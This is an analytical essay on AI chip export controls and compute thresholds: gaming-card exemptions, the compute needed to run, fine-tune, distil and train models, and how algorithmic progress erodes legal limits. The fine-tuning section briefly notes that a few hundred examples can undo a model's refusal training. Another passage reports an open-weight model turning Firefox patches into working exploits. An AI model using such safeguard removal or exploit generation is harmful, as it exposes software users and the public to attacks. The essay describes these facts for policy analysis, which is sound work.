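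The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. Part of it comes from the B300's unusually high 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the B300 is about 15 times as fast as the H20 and 2.3 times as fast as the H200. It has only twice the memory bandwidth of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200. The study found that memory bandwidth has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a fixed limit on it would take longer to produce a wide gap. The comparison is also between single chips, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The H200 is only loosely open to China, because each sale still needs a licence.

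### Gaming cards

3A090's performance thresholds alone would cover many ordinary gaming cards. The RTX 4080, for example, falls well inside 3A090.a, with a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of 8.2. But a note to the category exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, including the RTX 4080. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card from the same generation, is slower, with a TPP of about 1,900, but is controlled more strictly because it does not qualify for the exemption.

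A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays in 3A090.a, but the 2023 rule let exporters use the notification procedure instead of applying for a full licence. Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China and released the 4090D.

In a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Erich Grunewald examined whether consumer GPUs undermine the export controls. Regulators were then mostly worried about training. In 2023 BIS asked for comments on how to cover only chips that raised concerns for "training large-scale AI systems". Gaming cards are poorly suited to such training because their links are slow, and matching the 16-bit speed of H100s with RTX 4090s takes almost four times as much power. Nvidia's software licence also forbids running its gaming cards in data centres, though a Chinese company beyond the reach of Nvidia's lawyers may ignore this.

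Since then, Nvidia has released the RTX 5090, which has a third more memory than the RTX 4090 and nearly 80% more memory bandwidth. Chinese workshops have moved RTX 4090 chips onto new boards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount, and coolers that fit in a server. Open-weight models that run on one or two such cards have become much more capable, so inference matters more than it did. The RTX 5090 launched at $2,000 and has over half the memory bandwidth of an H100, which cost $25,000 or more. In August 2025, a few months after the government's letter about the H20, Nvidia began selling a version of the 5090D with slower memory in China.

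So gaming cards still do little to undermine controls on training the largest models. But people can use them to run a good open-weight model, at least on a modest scale, and controls on data-centre chips don't prevent this.

The exemption for gaming cards appears to have survived the rule that BIS published in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement covers chips in 3A090, except memory, and computers and other products that contain them. A card that the note excludes from 3A090 would therefore be outside the new requirement, even in a data centre. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes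 mentions the exemption. The rule abolishes several licence exceptions, but those came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and the notification procedure for faster gaming cards predates that rule.

### Other ways to draw the line

Anyone with a sample of a chip can check it against a test based on specifications. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. But chip companies design their products to fit whatever limits a rule sets. Nvidia brought out the A800, H800, H20, RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D to fit such limits in less than three years.

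Specifications are also hard to use at the factory. A manufacturer such as TSMC receives a pattern to print and may not know how fast the finished chip will be. In 2023 BIS told manufacturers to be suspicious when a chip for a Chinese company had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The memory condition excludes chips like the RTX 4090, which has 76 billion transistors but uses ordinary graphics memory.

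BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is in 3A090.a and meant for data centres. The 2025 rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption, and the November 2026 rule narrows them for designers in certain countries (BIS, 2026). The presumption will catch some harmless chips, but it doesn't depend on customers describing their chips honestly.

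Marketing is a weaker test than speed. It spares gamers a lot of trouble at almost no cost to the government, and it works reasonably well while a seller wants to keep its gaming and data-centre products apart, as Nvidia does because it charges far more for data-centre products. But the test depends on what the seller intends, and buyers can use the chips for something else. Nvidia has used the same chip design in a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and a data-centre card, the L40S. In 2023, BIS asked for a more specific definition of chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres.

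Rules can also consider how many chips a customer has, which makes sense for AI because one gaming card poses far less risk than ten thousand. US law already takes this approach to supercomputers, which it defines as machines with at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion FLOP/s) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s reach the 32-bit figure, as do about 1,900 RTX 5090s, regardless of how Nvidia markets them. The new data-centre requirement also uses a total, the combined TPP of the chips that serve Chinese companies.

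Chips are hard to count at the point of sale because a seller usually sees only its own sales, and a buyer can split an order between several dealers. One company complained to BIS that an operator could stay below the supercomputer threshold when it bought equipment, then quietly upgrade with parts from another supplier. BIS replied that it expected exporters to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business, and did not expect a signed statement from every computer user in China. Counting works better at the data centre, where the operator knows how many chips it has.

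A test based on use comes closest to what governments care about. The November 2026 rule uses one to exempt systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media. A similar exemption could help climate scientists and materials researchers. But an operator can switch a chip in minutes from recommending videos to training a language model, and nothing about the chip would reveal the change. The rule requires a new licence if a change in use brings a data centre under the control. To enforce this requirement, BIS would need reliable information from inside foreign data centres long after the chips had left the United States.

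## How little compute useful AI work takes

A limit on chips works only if the AI work that worries governments needs more compute than the limit allows. The compute floor of a kind of AI work is the least compute with which someone can do it. "Useful AI work" can mean at least five things, and their floors are up to millions of times apart. The floors also fall as developers find more efficient methods, so these figures are for late 2026:

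| What "useful" means | Least hardware | Compute | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a capable open-weight model | one gaming card | 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token | about $2,000 to buy |
| Adapting one | one gaming card for two hours, or eight H100s for three days | 6 × 10¹⁷ to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | up to about $2,000 |
| Training a small or specialised model | eight H100s for four hours, or a thousand for two months | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $100 to $5 million |
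| Training a model near the frontier | 3,200 to 32,000 H100s for three months | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | $20 million to $200 million for the final run |
| Running many agents, or doing frontier research | 150,000 H100s or more, all year | no fixed total | billions of dollars a year |

The rental costs are calculated assuming that an H100 costs $3 an hour and reaches 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. The "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.

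### Running an open-weight model

Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The main obstacle is having enough memory on the graphics card. Many users compress the parameters to about 4 bits each, which makes the model slightly less accurate. A model with 30 billion parameters then takes up about 15 gigabytes, and the card also needs room for the software and the intermediate results of the conversation.

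Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, allows about 2 gigabytes of memory for the software and 7 for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. By this estimate, an RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 one of up to 40 billion. The 7 gigabytes seems high, because Llama 3 70B, which is more than twice the size of a 30-billion-parameter model, needs less than 3 gigabytes for a conversation of that length. Many 30-billion-parameter models therefore fit on the RTX 4090 too. Reasoning models need more memory because they write out long workings before they answer and can use 20,000 tokens.

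An RTX 5090 can read a model of this size from memory about 110 times a second, so it can generate up to that many tokens a second for one user. That is much faster than anyone reads, and fast enough for an agent, a program in which a model works through a task by itself in many steps.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card trailed the best models of any kind by about 6 to 12 months, depending on the test. It counted models of up to 28 billion parameters for the period of the RTX 4090, and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted one straight line to these models' scores over time and another to the best scores of any model, then calculated the average gap between the lines in months. The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects; 6.3 months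 on an index that combines several tests, including those two; and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

The gap in everyday use is probably wider than seven months. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, and the lag was longest on the one measure that has no fixed list of questions. Epoch AI has not published a newer figure for gaming cards, but the models have kept improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the best model that fits on an Apple laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on the same combined index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The maximum memory stayed the same over that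 period. The later model fits only if many of its parameters are stored at about 2 bits each, which likely makes it somewhat less accurate.

The best open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card or a laptop. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each one's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

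Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

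The AI model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up nearly 600 gigabytes, so it just fits on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Such a server rents for about $24 an hour. Anyone who can pay that can run a private copy of a model about as good as the best one on sale six months ago.

Some dangerous work is already possible at this scale. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, enough to rent eight H100s for less than two days.

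### Adapting a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, like any other training. It also needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the training program stores several working numbers for each. Fully fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, or a server with eight H100s.

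Another method, LoRA, reduces the compute needed by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones, often under 1% of the total. The program doesn't have to calculate how the error changes with each original parameter, so the compute falls to about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The original parameters can also stay compressed at 4 bits, so the job fits on a gaming card. Adapting a 30-billion-parameter model to 5,000 of a company's customer letters, each 1,000 tokens long, takes 4 × 30 billion × 5 million = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about two hours on an RTX 5090 at 40% of its peak speed.

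Fine-tuning on very few examples can change a model a lot. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. In Epoch AI's data, the original model scores 47% on GPQA Diamond and the fine-tuned model, s1, scores about 60%. A thousand solutions can't teach a model much science, so the fine-tuning must mostly have drawn on knowledge that Qwen already had. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can also undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

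### Distillation

The solutions that the researchers used for s1 came from a Google model. AI developers call this distillation: they train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects its answers and workings, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. (In the original, stricter sense, the student also learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which companies usually keep to themselves.)

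DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and four sizes of Qwen2.5 as students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond.

| | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
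| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on AIME, and does only a little better than chance on the science questions. Distillation transfers a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge, which takes up room in the parameters.

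According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion = 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight rented H100s could do that in less than three days, for about $1,600. But distillation requires a teacher and a student that have already been trained. Alibaba trained the student, Qwen2.5 32B, on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's database of models gives the same figure for R1. Training the two models therefore took about 9,000 times as much compute as the distillation, and would have cost about $15 million at the same rental price. When a developer reports that a capable model cost almost nothing to train, the figure may leave out earlier models that someone else paid to train.

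Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps companies with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and by much more for a single skill, but doubts that it can close a tenfold gap. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on distillation's benefit, since the developers also used other methods. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Lambert is more sceptical about the benefit. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that Chinese companies don't use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning,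 the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, because it would cost too much and help too little.

Chip controls can delay models that take a lot of compute to train, and therefore the low-compute models that depend on them. Once a high-compute model is available, the controls do little to stop anyone from distilling it. Its owner can still block suspicious customers or refuse to sell access, unless it has published the weights.

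### Training a small or specialised model

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot from nothing. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, described the cheapest version, which takes four hours on eight H100s and costs about $100. At 40% of peak speed that comes to

8 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 14,400 seconds = 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

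nanochat's documentation gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ and compares the chatbot's ability to a kindergartener's. It can hold a conversation, though not always a coherent one.

Karpathy then tried to match GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model of 2019, on a score that combines 22 tests. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours of training for about $73, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours by mid-March. GPT-2 wrote plausible paragraphs but could not reliably follow an instruction. Nobody would now choose a model like that for office work, and it poses hardly any danger.

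A small amount of compute can do much more when the task is narrow. Mozilla describes a model that diagnoses disease in cassava plants from a photograph of a leaf and runs on a farmer's phone without a signal. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to attract large companies.

Scientific models can also take little compute to train. The weather model GraphCast took at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP, even if its 32 chips ran at full speed for all four weeks of training. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, took a few times less. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Researchers who train such models can usually manage with a few dozen chips, and good data is harder to find.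 A limit on chips low enough to stop a dangerous specialised model, such as one that helps to design toxins, would therefore also stop much ordinary science.

General models that fit on a gaming card are much more expensive to train. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, took 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's database. A thousand H100s would need a little over two months to do this, which would cost about $5 million. The cost is high partly because developers train small models on far more text than they would if they cared only about training costs. According to Epoch AI, recent open-weight models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as an influential 2022 study recommended. The developer pays more for training once, and every user can then run the model on cheaper hardware.

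### Training near the frontier

Outsiders have probably overestimated how much compute the best models take to train. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It was natural to expect them to use more than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both from February 2025, which Epoch AI's database puts at 3.5 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

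According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some used considerably less. He expects a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs to cover more Claude models than one of 10²⁶, so the training compute of some models probably falls between the two.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 32,000 H100s about three months and costs roughly $200 million. It uses two million times as much compute as training the first nanochat model. The 32,000 chips are only 0.16% of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates at around 20 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3,200 H100s about three months.

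The final training run is only a small part of what a leading developer spends, because its researchers first test new methods on small models, then on larger ones, and drop most of them. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025. At $3 an hour, that would rent about 150,000 H100s for the whole year, enough for some twenty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that copies published methods can skip many of the experiments, but apparently not most of them. MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

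### Training spread over many sites

Pooling results after every step is very slow when the chips are in different places. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. If computing a step takes ten seconds, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting.

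Researchers have found that sites can exchange results much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, a hundred steps, and then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. If they also compress the changes to 8 bits per number, each site sends 10 gigabytes after every 1,000 seconds of work. Sending this takes 80 seconds, so the chips are idle only about 7% of the time. The averaging makes each step slightly less effective.

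In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training a 10-billion-parameter model this way, using a trillion tokens and machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Groups working over the internet have since trained larger models, but these are still far below the frontier. Large companies have had more success because they own their sites. Google and OpenAI have both trained leading models across several data centres with fast private connections.

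Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find, as Ansari warned, but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three months would still need about 400 servers with eight H100s each. Each server draws around 10 kilowatts, so an inspector looking for unusual electricity use would miss them if each were in a different building. But someone would still have to rent the 3,200 chips or buy them for about $80 million. Distributed training therefore weakens rules that depend on spotting large data centres more than rules on sales.

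### Running many agents and doing frontier research

The number of agents that a stock of chips can run depends heavily on how much memory each agent needs. Llama 3 70B needs about 33 gigabytes for an agent that has read 100,000 tokens of code. A server with eight H100s has 570 gigabytes left after loading the model at 8 bits, enough for 17 such agents, each writing about 40 tokens a second. A hundred H100s could run about 200 of these agents, and 100,000 H100s could run 200,000. Newer models store their intermediate results more compactly, so the same chips can run more agents, but 100,000 H100s would still run about 1,000 times as many as a hundred.

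The same chips can do more each year. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on difficult tests falls by a factor of about five to ten a year because of better chips, better algorithms and competition. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that worldwide demand for tokens still seems to be growing faster than supply, so a developer with spare chips can easily find uses for them.

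Some of that work is AI research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase in pace probably comes from AI's help with the research. This help requires compute both to run the agents and to run the experiments they design.

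### Whether small-scale AI makes chip controls pointless

Critics can use nearly all of these figures against chip controls. A gaming card can run a model that would have been among the best in the world about a year earlier. Adapting the model costs less than a laptop, and downloaded weights can't be recalled. Critics can therefore argue that the controls inconvenience honest buyers without stopping the people they are aimed at.

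Anthropic's disclosure extended the objection to frontier models. The next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would have let researchers publish better algorithms, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ FLOP or less is enough, many more groups of chips could exploit those algorithms. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may well have used more compute.

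That reply is fair but doesn't help much, because even several times 10²⁶ FLOP is a small share of the world's compute. One per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, gathered in one place, could do six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Sales controls therefore have less room for leaks than the size of a frontier run suggests, at least if the leaked chips go to a single buyer.

Supporters' better answer is that the number of chips matters even if useful work can be done with few. A group with a hundred chips and a company with a hundred thousand can run the same open-weight model, but the company can run a thousand times as many copies and test a thousand times as many ideas. Kaplan, whose figures did much to revive the objection, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI similarly expects a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute to stay behind, since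 the rivals can copy its methods as easily as it copies theirs.

It is less clear how much this lead matters. Chinese developers have less compute than American ones, partly because of export controls, yet by Raschka's figures the best Chinese open-weight model is only three months behind. The lead may matter more if AI speeds up research mainly for those who can run a lot of it, as Epoch AI expects in the next few years.

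So the objection is strong when one copy of a model is enough to do serious harm, such as writing a working attack on a browser. Chip controls can't prevent that harm once a good enough model is public. At best they delay the model, and defenders can use the extra months to fix their software. The objection is weak when the harm needs hundreds of thousands of agents working at once, or a research programme that outpaces everyone else's, because governments have a much better chance of controlling the very large number of chips required.

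## How long a fixed compute limit keeps its meaning

A limit written into law stays the same until somebody amends it, while AI developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The table lists the main compute limits in force or under discussion in December 2026. The first three apply to the number of operations used to train one model, and the other two apply to the number of chips.

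| Limit | Where | What crossing it brings | What fits below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | California, New York | safety and reporting duties | most Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU; Anthropic's draft US bill | stricter duties for the most capable models | Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek's R1 |
| 10²³ operations | EU | basic duties for general-purpose models | nanochat, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model |
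| 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | US remote-access rule | an export licence | training Gemma 3 27B in three months, or running about 1,600 coding agents |
| 16 H100-equivalents | proposed treaty | international monitoring | running Amazon's Ergo, or adapting a 32-billion-parameter model |

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the main training run.

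The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer has to test it for dangers and report serious incidents. The lower EU figure is only a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a bill in the US Congress that would also use 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The treaty is a 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

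### Converting chips into operations

A limit on chips caps the speed of calculation, so the total depends on how long the chips run. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by a bit length of 16 gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is about 758 H100s. If they reach 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they do

750,000 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Gemma 3 27B happened to take this much compute to train. The same chips would need about four and a half months to train R1, a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

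Sixteen H100s running for a year, or 31.5 million seconds, do

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million = 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3, the OpenAI model that in 2020 first showed many people what language models could do, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Two servers with eight H100s each could train it in about 19 months.

Both results assume 16-bit arithmetic, and chips are faster with shorter numbers. At 8 bits, 758 H100s could do 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Under the same TPP limit, chips that also double their speed at 4 bits could do over 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU's upper threshold. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly at 4 bits in 2025. A TPP limit becomes looser as developers learn to train with shorter numbers, while a limit on total operations is unaffected.

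Chip limits have one advantage over operation counts, though. They also restrict how many copies of a finished model someone can run, which a training threshold does not.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It rises when someone finds a better network design, chooses better training text or improves the way training adjusts the model's parameters. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate how much of models' improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods.

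Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They first put all the models on a single scale of ability, assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the difficulty of the test. Their model of progress is then

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants to keep ability constant while b rises by that much can cut compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

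The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Using one Llama generation at a time gives annual gains of five, four and twenty times, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year.

More recent progress may be faster. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025. Tests of the models' abilities haven't shown a similar acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

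The next table shows how long it would take before a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today could be trained within each smaller limit, if efficiency improves equally at every scale.

| Limit | Reduction needed | At 2 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 times | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 758 H100s for 90 days | 43 times | 5.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 16 H100s for a year | 500 times | 9 years | 3.5 years |
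| 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times | 10 years | 3.9 years |

A government could respond by lowering its limit each year. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below three after a year and below one after 19 months. After two and a half years, it would equal a single RTX 4090, measured by 16-bit speed. A treaty that restricted research would presumably slow these gains, but even a twofold annual gain would bring the limit down to one H100 in four years.

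### Whether small developers gain as much

The assumption of equal gains at every scale could be badly wrong, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated it by training small language models with older and newer methods.

An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so the measured total was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying them together. With generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, their total was still less than 100-fold.

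The researchers found much of the missing gain in the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, while a transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. When the researchers extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and added the other improvements, they got a total gain of 3,360 times. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can do in a few minutes, the gain could be as little as 20 times.

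If this also holds for future methods, compute limits would stay meaningful for longer. A developer limited to 10²³ FLOP would gain less from each new idea than one with 10²⁶, so the times in the table would be too short. But even the study's large scale is below every limit in the table, so a developer with 16 H100s already gets the full benefit of the transformer. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the result at 10²² FLOP is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers have introduced since 2023.

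*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had already tested whether better methods change the benefit of extra compute, and concluded that any such change was negligible. But it relied on published results from many different models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence on this point, though they used much smaller models.

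*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large models but suggests that rising compute budgets may be the reason. Developers who expected to have ten times as much compute the next year had reason to look for methods that worked well at that scale. If a treaty limited everyone to 16 H100s, researchers would look for methods that work within that limit, though nobody knows how many they would find.

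### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the laws

Legislators chose 10²⁶ operations to single out the most powerful models. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier, so the threshold now misses much of what it was meant to cover. California's broader way of counting compute doesn't bring these models over the threshold because, according to backslashN, Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning.

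Anthropic probably still has duties as a company under California's law, because one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer. On LessWrong, Nesov suggests that training the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations and that training several Opus models took fewer. If so, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would apply to Mythos and Fable but not to those Opus models. The law would not apply to a more efficient company that never trained a model above the threshold.

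The bill's critics worry instead that the limit will cover too many companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned that a limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He put the limit at about a hundredth of the compute used by leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's post appeared four days later. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than ten times the limit, and some may have used less than the limit itself. Sacks is still right that more small companies will cross a fixed line as chips get cheaper. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more companies that pose little danger while missing a growing number of dangerous models.

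Reinforcement learning is one reason training compute has become harder to interpret. In Kaplan's figures, as reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting text but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but the same amount of compute can add very different abilities depending on where a developer uses it.

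The disclosure matters more for treaties than for reporting laws. Another LessWrong user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers of Plan A had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov estimated that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods found since then save a factor of three, a secret project would now need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That is still 43 times what 758 H100s can do in 90 days. A treaty that tracked chips well could probably detect a project of that size today, but another two or three years of progress would make a project matching Fable 5.0 much harder to detect.

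### Wider access and a moving frontier

Greater efficiency helps developers with many chips as well as those with few. Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more people can afford to build a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone can build a better model with the compute they already have.

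Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and another 10²⁴, and efficiency improves sixfold for both. The smaller developer can now do what used to take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger one what used to take 6 × 10²⁶. The smaller developer has improved a great deal but is no closer to the leader. If new methods work better at large scale, it falls further behind.

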